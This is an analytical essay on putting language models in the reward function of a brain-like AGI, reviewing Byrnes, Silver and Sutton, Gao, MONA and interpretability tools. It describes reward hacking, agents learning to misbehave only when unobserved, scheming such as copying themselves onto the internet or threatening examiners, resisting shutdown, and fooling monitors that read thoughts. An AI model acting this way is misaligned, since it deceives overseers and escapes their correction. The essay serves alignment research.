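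People or other AI systems can also watch for signs of trouble without trying to fix the judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent that could not see the judge flagged all six runs in which the learner had exploited it. This is encouraging, but six runs is a small sample, and an auditor built on a language model might be persuaded in the same way as Liu's gold judge.

### From language models to a brain-like learner

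The argument that a search for high scores finds errors as well as real quality applies to any learner. Errors on unfamiliar behaviour are probably a bigger problem for an agent that starts from nothing, because its behaviour changes far more during training than a language model's does. A reward model trained on a beginner's behaviour would have little basis for judging an expert's. Systems such as ONI and RL-VLM-F, which update the reward as the agent learns, are better designed for this than Motif or Whittingham's robot.

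Gao's numbers don't apply to brain-like agents, because they describe single written answers and measure distance from a model that could already write well. An agent that begins with random movements has to move far from its starting policy to become useful, so a large KL divergence would not show that it was exploiting its judge. Stopping training early would also be a weak safeguard, because a brain-like AGI would still be incompetent, whereas a language model keeps the abilities it had before. Byrnes argues that mild optimisation would cripple a brain-like AGI.

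The effect of a learner's capability on exploitation is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same amount of over-optimisation. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern of undeserved credit in models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts Gao's result with an earlier finding that more capable agents often earn a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. The two findings need not conflict, because a larger language model trained in the same way may contain more knowledge without searching any harder for flaws in its reward.

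None of Gao's models could deliberately manipulate a judge, and the team warns that its curves may not hold for systems that can. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that in August 2026 the evaluator METR found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how they were scored.

In Lyu's experiments, a learner had to produce a worthless answer by chance before it could learn that the answer earned reward. A curious agent would try more strange things and so find more of the judge's flaws. The NetHack agent in the misalignment by composition case found the hallucinated oracle by trial and error, even though this took a long chain of unlikely steps. An agent with a good world model might not need to stumble on a flaw, because it could plan to exploit what its judge misses. This is a reasonable extrapolation from how planning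 works, but these experiments don't measure it.

Someone could begin to measure it by repeating Gao's design with an agent like SENSEI's, which learns from scratch and uses a world model. The gold standard could be a hand-written reward in a simulated world, and the proxy could be a reward model trained on a language model's verdicts. The agent would train well past the point where its score on the hand-written reward peaked, with planning in some runs and not in others. If planning made the peak come earlier or the fall steeper, curves fitted to today's language models would be too optimistic for a brain-like AGI.

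## Putting a language model in the reward slot of a brain-like AGI

Proposals for the reward function of a far more powerful learner exist so far only in essays and book chapters. In the best known, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose using a neural network to determine what to reward. A more direct idea is to train a model to classify behaviour as good or bad and use its output as the reward. Byrnes has criticised both.

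### A reward that adapts to its user

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from their own continuous experience over months or years. They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates an agent's proposal before anyone has tried it. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its rater underestimates. They would rather reward measured results, such as exam scores, carbon dioxide levels or the strength of a new material. People can supply such measurements too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

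No single measurement would suit an assistant that handles many different requests, so one proposal is to put a neural network inside the reward function. The network receives the agent's interactions with the user and its surroundings, and outputs one number. If the user asks for help learning Spanish, the network might return the user's exam results. The user can also report how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust the network.

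The chapter gives no formula, but a simple version would be a weighted sum. If x₁ to xₙ are the measured signals and w₁ to wₙ their weights, the reward is

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The agent learns to maximise R, while a slower process changes the weights to maximise the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. Eureka had a similar structure, since it searched for the reward function whose agent scored best on F. Here the user's satisfaction replaces F, and the search continues while the agent works. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could steer a large amount of autonomous learning.

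They also present this as a safety feature. In the familiar example of an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible, people would become alarmed long before it used up the Earth's resources, and the network could respond by changing the reward. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. The chapter is a sketch and reports no experiments.

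The network would have to work out from a typed request which measurements matter. Silver and Sutton do not specify a language model for this, but one is the obvious candidate. The language model would select what to measure, and the results would determine the reward. Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement would not apply, because the model would not have to rate plans in advance.

Byrnes's reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, goes through the reward signals one at a time. If the reward is the result of a Spanish exam in five years, a capable agent could bribe or threaten the examiner. It could also send out copies of itself to earn or steal money, in case money helps. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Silver suggested on a podcast that a system could respond to signs of human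 distress and happiness, though he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes answers that an agent could get a higher score by changing people so that they show fewer signs of distress.

He imagines a hundred such signals and calls the space of possible weightings a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every weighting leads to a dangerous agent, no method for choosing among them helps. The paperclip correction has the same weakness as the debugging loop, because it works only while the agent can't stop people's alarm from reaching the reward function.

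This is a strong argument against weighted sums of sensor readings, but a weaker one against a network that can recognise bribery. A language model that read a record of the exam could return zero if the agent had threatened the examiner, which no weighting of exam scores could do. But the model would then be judging the agent's conduct as well as choosing measurements, and those judgments would have to stay reliable while a powerful agent learned from them.

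### A classifier of good and bad behaviour

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues with an imagined language-model researcher, who suggests collecting examples of AI behaviour that people consider good or bad, training a classifier on them, and using the classifier as the reward function of a brain-like AGI. Companies already train language models in roughly this way. A commenter on the essay proposes a more modern version, in which a language model judges behaviour against plain-English instructions. Byrnes refers the commenter to his reply to the imagined researcher.

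His answer begins with the difference between selecting behaviour and building it. In a language model, reward only slightly shifts which behaviours are selected, because pretraining has already supplied them. A brain-like AGI would start out barely able to do more than writhe around, so reward would have to help build its behaviour.

He thinks developers therefore couldn't protect the judge by restraining the learner. Restraint does little harm to a language model, since heavy training on people's ratings tends to make it less capable anyway, but in a brain-like AGI it would block the learning that makes the agent useful.

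The agent would therefore have to optimise strongly for the judge's verdicts, and the experiments on over-optimisation showed that this leads to exploiting the judge's errors. The imagined researcher replies that this is harmless, because a language model that over-optimises its reward prints "bean bean bean" or something equally useless rather than seizing power. Byrnes attributes this to the weakness of today's reinforcement learning. People can carry out complicated plans that work the first time, such as a moon landing or a palace coup, and he thinks they do so with a much better form of reinforcement learning. An agent with that ability and a faulty judge would pursue strange goals competently.

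Finally, he argues that even a judge that correctly assessed everything it saw would teach the wrong lesson, because it can penalise only the wrongdoing it detects. Its rewards therefore fit "don't get caught" as well as they fit "don't do anything wrong".

The claim about building behaviour from nothing is the easiest to dispute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, comments under the essay that if the field returns to agents like MuZero, developers will probably build language models into them. MuZero is a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model of its game. Greenblatt expects the change to be gradual and thinks many present safety techniques would carry over. Such an agent would start with some decent habits, and developers could restrain its learning without losing all of its ability. How much this helps would depend on how much of that ability still came from reward.

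The argument about getting caught applies to any agent that can learn what its judge misses, regardless of where the agent's abilities come from.

### Being good and not getting caught

Byrnes (2025) develops this last argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. He calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, never on what the agent is thinking, after the school of psychology that studied behaviour and refused to discuss thoughts. Game scores, Silver and Sutton's measured signals and verdicts on videos are all behaviorist. Curiosity rewards are an exception, such as SENSEI's second reward, which depended on how much the agent's own predictions disagreed. But Byrnes thinks curiosity makes an agent harder to align, so a reward isn't safe just because it depends on the agent's internal states.

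Suppose the cleaning robot gets a reward of 5 for cleaning a room properly. It can also sweep the dirt under the rug, which is forbidden but saves enough time to do a second room, so it gets 10. The judge subtracts 50 if it detects the shortcut. If the probability of detection is p, the average reward for the shortcut is 10 − 50p.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Average reward for the shortcut | Reward for proper cleaning |
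|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is at home | 50% | −15 | 5 |
| Nobody is at home | 5% | 7.5 | 5 |

The robot learns to clean properly when someone is home and to sweep dirt under the rug when nobody is. The judge penalized every shortcut it detected and never wrongly flagged one, but training still reinforced taking shortcuts when nobody is watching. Proper cleaning earns more reward on average only if the chance of detection is above 10%.

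A larger penalty deters the robot only while the chance of detection stays high enough. If the judge subtracts 500, the shortcut in the empty house is worth 10 − 25 = −15, and the robot gives it up. But if the robot finds a way to cut the chance of detection to 0.5%, the shortcut is worth 7.5 again. Large penalties also make false accusations more harmful. If the judge wrongly accused an honest robot 1% of the time, the robot would lose an average of 5 per room, which is all that it earns by cleaning properly.

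What the robot learns also depends on which situations it can tell apart. If its value function treats all rug-sweeping the same, and half of it happens in each situation, the average is −3.75 and the robot stops doing it everywhere, as its designers intended. A better learner that can distinguish an empty house from an occupied one learns the exception instead. Good behaviour in a weak agent is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger agent with the same reward will behave.

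A robot can also stay honest by luck. Suppose its estimate for the shortcut in an empty house starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards each result. After 19 undetected shortcuts, the estimate is 8.65. One detection lowers it to 3.78, below the 5 for honest work. A robot that always picked the option with the higher estimate would go back to proper cleaning and might never try the shortcut again. But one that still experimented would prefer cheating again after only three more undetected shortcuts.

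Byrnes argues that an agent could learn "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" even though "follow the rules" is simpler, because today's agents already learn exceptions of this kind. In Pac-Man, touching a ghost is bad except when the ghosts have turned blue, and a value function can easily learn this exception when it helps predict reward.

Byrnes then goes much further. He expects an agent with such habits to become a schemer, which pretends to cooperate while it looks for a chance to do something far worse. His main example is an AI in a laboratory that wants to put a copy of itself on the internet, where the copy could gather money and power and help the original with whatever it wanted. If the original wanted to win video games, the copy could buy computing time and break back into the laboratory's system to improve it. If the original wanted to write a great scientific paper,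 the copy could run experiments and hire ghostwriters. Byrnes counts an AI that wants to copy itself in this way as a schemer even if it never gets the opportunity.

The arithmetic about the rug doesn't establish this. The robot learned to cheat from many rewarded attempts, whereas an agent that has never escaped has never been rewarded for escaping. It would have to generalize a liking for getting away with things from small, familiar cases to a much larger, unfamiliar one. Byrnes describes a gradual progression from flattery to manipulation, and from leaving out a detail to covering one's tracks. After criticism in the comments, he de-emphasized this passage and noted that it wasn't decisive. He also concedes that learning algorithms don't always find the strategy with the highest reward.

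Byrnes argues from reasoning about algorithms and comparisons with people, and he reports no experiment. A small experiment could train a planning agent in a simulated house with blind spots, penalise any wrongdoing the judge sees, and then offer the agent a kind of wrongdoing it has never tried. If the agent took the new opportunity only when unobserved, the small habit would have spread as he expects.

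### Traps, labels and better judges

Developers could set honeypots, which are monitored situations that look like safe opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes recommends them as a check but doubts that they would change what an agent wants. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been harshly punished after each of several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the gates open and a bus outside is about to leave for a safe country, he will get on the bus. The punishments taught him which escapes fail, but he still wants to escape.

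The prisoner comparison assumes part of what it is meant to show. The prisoner wanted freedom before he tried to escape, while an agent's wants come from its rewards. If traps caught every attempt to cheat from the beginning, the agent would have no successful cheating to learn from. But the judge would surely miss something during a long training run. The agent would then be rewarded for cheating and have a reason to study how the attempts that succeed differ from those that are caught.

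More labelled examples would make a classifier more accurate on the kinds of behaviour that its labellers saw and understood, but would help little with behaviour that fooled them. Byrnes adds that a strong learner would also find unfamiliar inputs that the classifier scores strangely, and that a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour would discourage inventive solutions too.

Another commenter argues that checking work is often easier than doing it and that spam filters hold up fairly well against spammers, and suggests making the judge as capable as the agent. Byrnes answers that spam filters improved through the usual debugging loop, which doesn't help against an agent that conceals its failures. He also thinks that a judge able to follow the agent's reasoning would need to plan and learn as well as the agent does. The judge would then itself be an aligned AGI, which nobody knows how to build.

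Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on people's preferences, favours a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". Byrnes, who quotes this 2022 remark, isn't sure what Christiano has in mind, but takes it to mean that AI assistants would help people monitor the agent. He grants that such assistants might keep the agent from sliding far into deception, but argues that they would miss some cases, so the agent would still learn to want to avoid detection. If developers had trained the assistants with the same sort of reward, the assistants would be scheming too.

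This answer seems to demand too much of the judge. In the rug example, the judge didn't need to catch every shortcut. Any chance above 10% of catching one was enough, provided the robot couldn't predict which ones would slip through. Misses do the most damage when the agent can predict them. If the judge catches half of all shortcuts but never looks behind the sofa, the robot can take shortcuts there with no chance of being caught. An improving judge would have to find such gaps before the agent did, or at least before the agent had collected much reward from them.

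One advantage of using a language model in this role is that it gets most of its behaviour from imitation, so it hasn't necessarily learned to scheme from the reward that trains the agent. Byrnes considers language models basically trustworthy, but wrote in June 2025 that they weren't competent enough to make a large difference. They have become much more capable since then, so this part of his answer is out of date.

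Byrnes's other doubts about such supervision have held up better. An agent that had spent six months planning a new company would base each decision on what it had learned along the way. A judge that examined one decision in a thousand would lack that background and would have to repeat most of the work to acquire it. The judge would also have to learn the agent's new concepts to understand its plans, and Byrnes worries that this could change the judge's own values.

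The commenter who proposed the plain-English judge also suggests giving the agent the goal of finding out what people want and doing it. The agent would take the language model's opinions as its starting guess about what people want and improve that guess through research. It would treat a high score from a fooled judge as a mistake, and when unsure, it would prefer plans that looked acceptable under every plausible view of what people want. Its abilities would grow only as its understanding of people grew. An agent with this goal would have no reason to exploit the language model. But a reinforcement learner gets its goals from its rewards, so the designers would first need a reward that produced a sincere wish to find out what people want, and they would face the original problem again with that reward.

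### Rewarding one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a different remedy, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). The agent learns only from the reward for its current step. That reward can include a judge's opinion of where the step is likely to lead, but it doesn't depend on what actually happens later.

Suppose the cleaning robot can turn the camera to the wall, after which the judge will never detect a shortcut. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning the camera is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while leaving it alone and cleaning properly is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An ordinary learner therefore turns the camera. Under MONA, the later reward of 10 doesn't count toward the earlier step, so the robot gets only the judge's rating of turning the camera, which is presumably low. MONA removes the reward for preparing to cheat, but not the reward for cheating within a single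 step. If the house is already empty, hiding dirt under the rug is rewarded as much as before.

Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would limit the agent too much. The judge has to see the point of a step before the agent gets credit for it, so the agent couldn't learn long plans that the judge doesn't understand. Silver and Sutton consider such plans one of the main benefits of learning from experience, and their objection to prejudgement applies to MONA. Byrnes agrees with them that a real AGI probably needs long-range goals, but he regards this as bad news because, in his view, the same inventive planning that makes an agent useful also makes it dangerous.

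The limit may be acceptable for some jobs. A household robot doesn't need plans that nobody can understand, and a language model with good foresight could approve many useful steps whose benefits come later. But a company that used MONA would miss out on the gains from plans that its own judge couldn't understand, while a less restricted competitor could pursue them.

Developers could also try to keep an agent too ignorant of its situation to deceive anyone. Byrnes accepts that this could work, but he doubts that such an agent would be capable enough to help protect the world from less restricted AIs, which he sees as the reason for building a safe agent.

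The most obvious evidence against Byrnes's view is that today's language models behave well. They have learned from imperfect judges for years, and training on people's ratings has not given them the goal of launching coups. Byrnes answers that few of their abilities come from this kind of training, and that it usually rewards one reply at a time, much as MONA does. Training on tasks that reward only success has already produced models that lie and cheat, but he doesn't count such obvious lies as scheming.

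If he is right, we can infer little about a brain-like AGI from the record of today's models. That also makes his prediction hard to check in advance, because good behaviour from models that learn mostly by imitation can't refute it, and crude dishonesty from models with more reward training supports it only weakly.

### The spider detector

The commenter with the plain-English judge eventually grants that a brain-like AGI might exploit a language model used as its reward function, but points out that the human brain relies on detectors with the same weakness. The brainstem seems to have a crude visual detector for spiders, and like other image classifiers, it can presumably make mistakes that a careful look would avoid. For example, someone could give a sleeper a nasty shock by hanging a toy spider beside the bed. This rarely happens because spiders make little effort to defeat the detector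 and the rest of the brain puts little effort into fooling it. A language model might work in an agent's steering subsystem under similar conditions, if the agent had little reason to look for ways to fool it.

This is a better reply than promising more accurate judges, because it is based on the premise that every judge has faults. It also fits Whittingham's cat experiment, where the robot gained nothing from the judge's errors if they were random.

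The spider detector has an easy job partly because people have little reason to exploit its errors. False alarms cause fear, which is unpleasant, so people seldom seek them out. Missing a real spider brings no benefit either, since the spider can still bite and the pain doesn't depend on the detector. The robot with the rug, however, gains 10 from every shortcut the judge misses. The same language model could therefore be reliable in one setting and useless in another, depending on what the agent gains from the model's errors.

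People sometimes work against their own drives. In the same exchange, the commenter had said that the brainstem manages to supervise something much smarter than itself. Byrnes replied that neither part of the brain is an agent with its own goals, but if we speak as though the steering subsystem wants people to eat, then people defeat it when they take Ozempic, a drug that reduces appetite. Caffeine and melatonin are similar cases. The commenter objected that many people with advanced technology developed these tricks, and no single brain discovers them alone. This is a fair point about people, but it is less reassuring about a powerful AGI, which would have access to the technology and might run as many copies.

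The commenter also points out that the steering subsystem is small, with about a tenth of the brain's volume by their rough estimate, and that its design has to fit in the genome. Yet most people grow up caring about others. If such a small system can produce this, a judge may not need to be as capable as the agent it trains. One possible explanation is that the steering subsystem reads signals from the learning subsystem and so uses some of its understanding, which would make its rewards non-behaviorist. Another is that evolution had millions of years to remove the worst faults, much longer than developers would have.

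A footnote in *Foom & Doom 2* partly agrees with the commenter. Byrnes thinks that human social instincts do involve trained classifiers, but simple ones that "don't have to be perfect", for instance to detect that a sound is probably a human voice. He expects a good reward function to consist mostly of readable code, and such a classifier could supply the code with a fact, such as whether a person is present. A language model could also supply such facts, while the code determined what to reward. But this alone would not keep the pressure on the model low, because if the code gave points whenever the model detected a smile, the agent would gain by producing anything the model classified as one.

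### What could be taught under low pressure

A language model could probably teach values that an agent can respect without giving up much reward. In Whittingham's house, the robot lost only a small part of the reward for reaching the fruit by going around the cat, so it could gain no more than that by fooling the judge. Many everyday courtesies are similar, such as knocking before entering a room, keeping quiet at night or handling other people's belongings gently. A language model contains a great deal of information about these, and nobody could write code for all of them.

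A language model in the reward slot might also teach an agent what to notice. A small reward for attending to voices, faces and signs of distress could help a young brain-like AGI learn about people early, as SENSEI's reward drew its agent to keys and doors. Because this reward is positive, an agent could collect it by staring at pictures of faces all day. The commenter mentions posters of Taylor Swift as an example of people exploiting their own visual detectors. A reward that shrinks with repetition, like Motif's, would limit this problem. But an agent can attend to people without caring about them, and it would also need to attend to them to manipulate them.

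With other values, the agent would have a strong incentive to fool the judge from the start. An agent can nearly always gain something by hiding its mistakes, taking extra money or computing power, or preventing people from switching it off. These advantages don't depend on any particular goal, which is why Byrnes's friend on the outside is useful to almost every agent. Honesty, restraint and acceptance of correction mean giving up these advantages, and they are also the values that matter most for safety, so a detector that works because nobody tries hard to fool it isn't suited to teaching them.

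Low pressure also doesn't necessarily stay low. Suppose the robot would lose 20 points' worth of work finding out when its judge overlooks some small rudeness, and the rudeness would then save it 0.1 points a day. The robot would make up the loss after 200 days, so the search is worthwhile if it will run for years but not if it will run for only a month. The robot might also find the gap by accident, without losing any work.

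An agent's gains from deceiving the language model can also grow. A household robot that has just started work loses almost nothing by honestly reporting a broken cup, and a language model could reward such reports for months without much risk. If the family later lets the robot manage their money, a false report could be worth far more to the robot, and it would have much stronger reasons to deceive the language model.

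## Judging thoughts, or teaching for a while and then stopping

A household robot that earns reward for honest reports has a reason to lie when a lie would benefit it a lot and the judge can't detect it. Designers could change how they use the judge. One proposal is to reward or penalise the agent for what it is thinking, so that it loses reward for planning a lie even if nobody would ever find out. Another is to teach the agent for a limited time and stop before it has learned where the judge makes mistakes. Byrnes has worked on both proposals and doesn't fully trust either.

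### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes thinks that people already learn from rewards for thoughts. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), a primer on his recent ideas, he gives the example of an important person saying something confusing to you, which you realise an hour later was a compliment. The realisation is pleasant, even though only your thoughts have changed.

Byrnes traces much of human decency to two rewards of this kind, which he describes most recently in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to believe a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe she is suffering. Approval reward applies when the friend is thinking about you, and it makes you want her to like you. It also gives you a fainter reward for imagining how you would look to her. He guesses that some people imagine this 10,000 times a day, and that pride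 consists largely of these small rewards.

He uses a spider to illustrate how such a reward could arise. The brainstem's crude spider detector can make a visible spider unpleasant, but it can't respond to one that someone knows is behind the sofa. The only clue to the hidden spider is that thinking about it has a lot in common with seeing one.

A value function can use that resemblance, but only for a while. Suppose the thought of a visible spider has a value of −1, and the thought of a hidden one starts at −0.8 because the two overlap. If the hidden spider brings no reward of its own, and each experience moves its value a tenth of the way towards zero, the value is −0.28 after 10 experiences and −0.10 after 20, so the person would learn to feel better by closing her eyes. If the thought of the hidden spider brings a reward of −0.8 every time, there is no error to correct, so the value stays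 at −0.8.

Byrnes calls this generalisation upstream of the reward signal. The resemblance affects the reward itself, so later learning doesn't erase the effect. He supposes that a Thought Assessor's prediction of fright can set off the fright. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he connects this with phobias. If the idea of a spider alone causes fright, the brain gets no signal that garden spiders are harmless, and the fear can persist through thousands of encounters.

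In his account, compassion works the same way. The brainstem has rough detectors for faces, voices and touch, and a predictor learns from them while other people are present. When nobody is there, the predictor stops learning but still responds to thoughts about people. This keeps someone who cheats an absent friend from learning that absent friends don't matter. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for the destruction of a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would know, and nothing there could affect him. He would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering hurts him immediately, a reason that an AGI with a behaviorist reward would not have.

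The evidence for this is mostly introspection and general reasoning about brains, and human history complicates it. A commenter under the 2025 essay points out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even among those who saw slaves suffer every day. The commenter thinks people learn much of their morality from culture, as part of their picture of the world, and only gradually come to feel it. If so, the innate circuits matter less than Byrnes supposes, and a language model, which contains a great deal of information about culture, could contribute more.

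Byrnes also doesn't want to copy sympathy alone. A powerful AGI that wanted everyone to feel pleasure might strap people to tables and give them heroin. He hopes approval reward would counteract this by making the AGI proud of following norms and respecting what people want.

### Translating a network's activity into text

A language model could supply rewards for thoughts if it could tell what a successor was thinking. Byrnes writes that designers would need an AGI with concepts that correspond to human emotions, and labels for those concepts that the reward code can use. The AGI must also use the concepts when it thinks about people, and the resulting thoughts must trigger reward. To get the labels, he leans towards letting the AGI watch a lot of video and then searching its network for the concepts it has formed. A language model could help by marking when someone in a video is embarrassed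 or relieved, so that programmers could look for activity in the network that comes and goes at the same moments.

The simplest tool for such a search is a linear probe. A beginner's guide, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, illustrates it with a network of three neurons. Researchers average the network's activity over many thoughts about cats to get a direction for cats, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. They can compare later activity with that direction, for instance by the cosine similarity that Rocamonde and colleagues used with CLIP. Activity of [0.9, 0.1, 0.3] scores 0.99, so the network is probably processing something about cats, while activity of [0.1, 0.9, 0.2] scores 0.19.

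A probe requires someone to choose the concept in advance. Researchers hoped to map all of a network's concepts at once, but different teams' maps of the same model differed. A feature that seemed to represent God also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text unrelated to religion. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

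Translation into plain text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) started with two copies of the language model they wanted to read. One copy learns to describe in words a list of numbers, h, that records the model's activity. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone, producing ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to bring ĥ as close to h as possible, so the description has to contain the information needed to reconstruct h.

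The descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models tried. A pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used the descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported the finding. However, training rewards a description only for helping the reconstruction, not for being true or readable. A false detail could survive if the second copy learned to ignore it, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code.

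In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved another tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. Their version sorts the activity into groups, fits a separate map to each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. It was better than the original at identifying the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present this as a preliminary result.

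Lindsey argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

All these tools read language models, and a brain-like AGI would be harder to read. The translator that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built begins as a copy of the model it describes, so it can already process that model's activity and write English. A copy of an AGI that had learned mainly by acting might not be able to write English. In that case, the AGI's designers would have to connect a separate language model to an unfamiliar network, and keep retraining the connection because the AGI would never stop learning.

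### Training on what the reader finds

*Brain-inspired LLM alignment*, a short proposal without experiments, sketches how a language model could score its own thoughts. The model proposes several possible next thoughts, each about a sentence long. Extra outputs of the same network score every thought for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and a hand-written function combines the scores into one number. The system keeps the best thought only if its number is positive, and acts on it only if the number is very high. The extra outputs learn from labels supplied by other AI models, so the labels can cover situations far too complicated for a brainstem to judge.

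The design avoids the translation problem because its thoughts are already sentences. But the scores mostly filter thoughts that the model produces anyway, much as the ban in the Jiminy Cricket study filtered commands. A brain-like AGI would need to receive the scores as reward so that they shaped what it wanted, and every mistake in the scores would then train it too.

The example of the robot that can hide dirt under the rug shows what such a reward would add. In an empty house, the behaviorist judge caught the shortcut 5% of the time, so the shortcut earned 7.5 on average, against 5 for proper cleaning. If a language model reads the robot's thoughts, detects the plan to hide dirt 60% of the time and subtracts 50 each time, the shortcut is worth 10 − 50 × 0.6 = −20 on average, whether or not anyone is home. The penalty can also arrive before the robot hides any dirt.

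This works only while the robot's thoughts stay readable. The robot won't think of the shortcut the same way each time, and the reader may recognise some versions less often than others. If the reader catches one version only 5% of the time, that version is worth 7.5 again and training strengthens it, even if the robot isn't trying to hide anything.

Something similar seems to happen in people. Byrnes notes that whether we empathise with someone or shut them out depends partly on which feels better. A man who finds it painful to think about a beggar's misery can give money, but he can also escape the pain without helping, by looking away or persuading himself that beggars don't mind the cold.

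Some thoughts may also have no translation. A successor that ran a company for years might invent concepts that no person has needed, and the reader would probably translate these as the nearest familiar idea. Fraser-Taliente's method is a partial check, because a description that leaves out something important should lead to a poor reconstruction. Programmers could treat a poor reconstruction as a warning, but penalising it would discourage the AGI from forming new concepts, and it would be much less useful without them.

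A commenter under Byrnes's essay on behaviorist rewards objects more generally that any imperfect reward for thoughts also fits the rule "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", where getting away with it would now include faking the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes replies that the argument applies to at least some such rewards, including curiosity, and that he hopes to work out whether it fails for others. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he still thinks a safe reinforcement learner needs rewards that depend on thoughts, but says they are not enough.

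The commenter's objection seems right when the agent keeps learning from the reader's scores of its thoughts. But the reader can still be useful, because fooling both a camera and a reader of the agent's thoughts is harder than fooling the camera alone, provided that the two don't make the same mistakes.

### Giving a concept a high value directly

Programmers could also avoid using reward to teach the value they care about most. In 2023, Byrnes described what he called a plan for mediocre alignment, which he considered the least bad he knew. The programmers would find the concept of human flourishing in the AGI's world model and edit the value function to give this concept a very high value.

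He compares this to a person whose hero announces that the moon is awesome. She suddenly values the moon highly, and anything she thinks of that involves it. She gazes at it, collects moon trading cards and would oppose a villain who planned to blow it up, although she has never received a reward for doing any of this.

In his simplified account, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts:

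V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Suppose flourishing has a value of 100 and everything else has a value of 0. If flourishing has a weight of 0.3 in a plan to open a clinic, the plan is worth 30. If it has a weight of 0.01 in a plan to count the bricks in a wall, that plan is worth 1. The AGI chooses the clinic, even though it has never learned from a reward for opening one.

If every other value were zero, the AGI might neglect to recharge its batteries. It would have to relearn which steps are useful, and each would acquire some value of its own. The programmers would therefore have to make sure that the value of flourishing never faded and that no other value ever rivalled it.

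A language model could help find the neurons that represent the right concept. Byrnes suggests that the AGI could watch videos while programmers record which neurons are active when someone says "human flourishing". But those neurons might represent a person saying the words, rather than flourishing itself. A language model could devise better tests, such as comparing the response to a film of people living well, in which nobody uses the phrase, with the response to a speech praising flourishing by a dictator whose people are starving. The right neurons should respond more strongly to the film. This work would take the language model a few weeks, and the AGI would gain nothing by fooling it.

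Concepts that describe the AGI's own motives would be harder to find. To locate "I am being helpful", programmers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, but they couldn't tell from its behaviour whether it was pretending. The timing is also difficult, because the AGI has to understand what flourishing is before programmers edit its values, but it must not yet be able or willing to stop them.

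### Continuing too long or stopping too soon

Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about this plan, and he now sees it as one end of a scale. A brain-like AGI learns both facts and desires. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's picture of the world but not their desires, while enjoying a new activity gives them a new desire. An AGI has to keep learning facts to be useful, but programmers could limit or stop the changes to its desires.

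Over-sculpting means letting reward shape those desires for so long that they also fit the reward function's mistakes. Under-sculpting means stopping while the desires are still unfinished. If a more capable version of Whittingham's robot kept learning from GPT-4o-mini, it might eventually exploit the judge's confusion of blood with spills. If the rewards stopped once the robot had learned to go around the cat, it would keep doing so and would not learn to exploit that confusion, but it would also learn nothing about a dog that arrived the following year.

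Stopping early works only if the agent learns the intended lesson before the mistaken one, and Byrnes doubts that it will. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require the agent to work out what other people believe. But getting caught has a more immediate effect, because the other person gets annoyed, so Byrnes expects the agent to learn "don't get caught" first. The standard remedies for overfitting would not help, since they rely on the intended pattern being simpler than the mistaken one.

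An agent whose desires stop changing also keeps what it learned first. Its values may depend on the order of its lessons, its surroundings and even the random numbers used to start training. Two robots with the same judge could end up with different attitudes to strangers because one met a burglar in its first week. Byrnes regards this as a minor danger, but it makes an agent harder to predict. With over-sculpting, designers can at least check what the reward function would score highly.

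Byrnes worries more about what happens to a concept when the agent meets situations that the concept doesn't cover. For example, it is unclear whether a helpful assistant should talk an unhappy believer out of a strict religion, because some things we associate with helpfulness count in favour and others against. A person who is unsure can think about the case from several angles and notice how she feels about it. An AGI without human social drives has no such feelings to consult. It might settle the question almost at random, or drop its old concept and feel nothing about the new ones. Byrnes thinks we overlook this because words like "flourishing" partly mean "good", so when we imagine applying them, we use our own moral sense without noticing.

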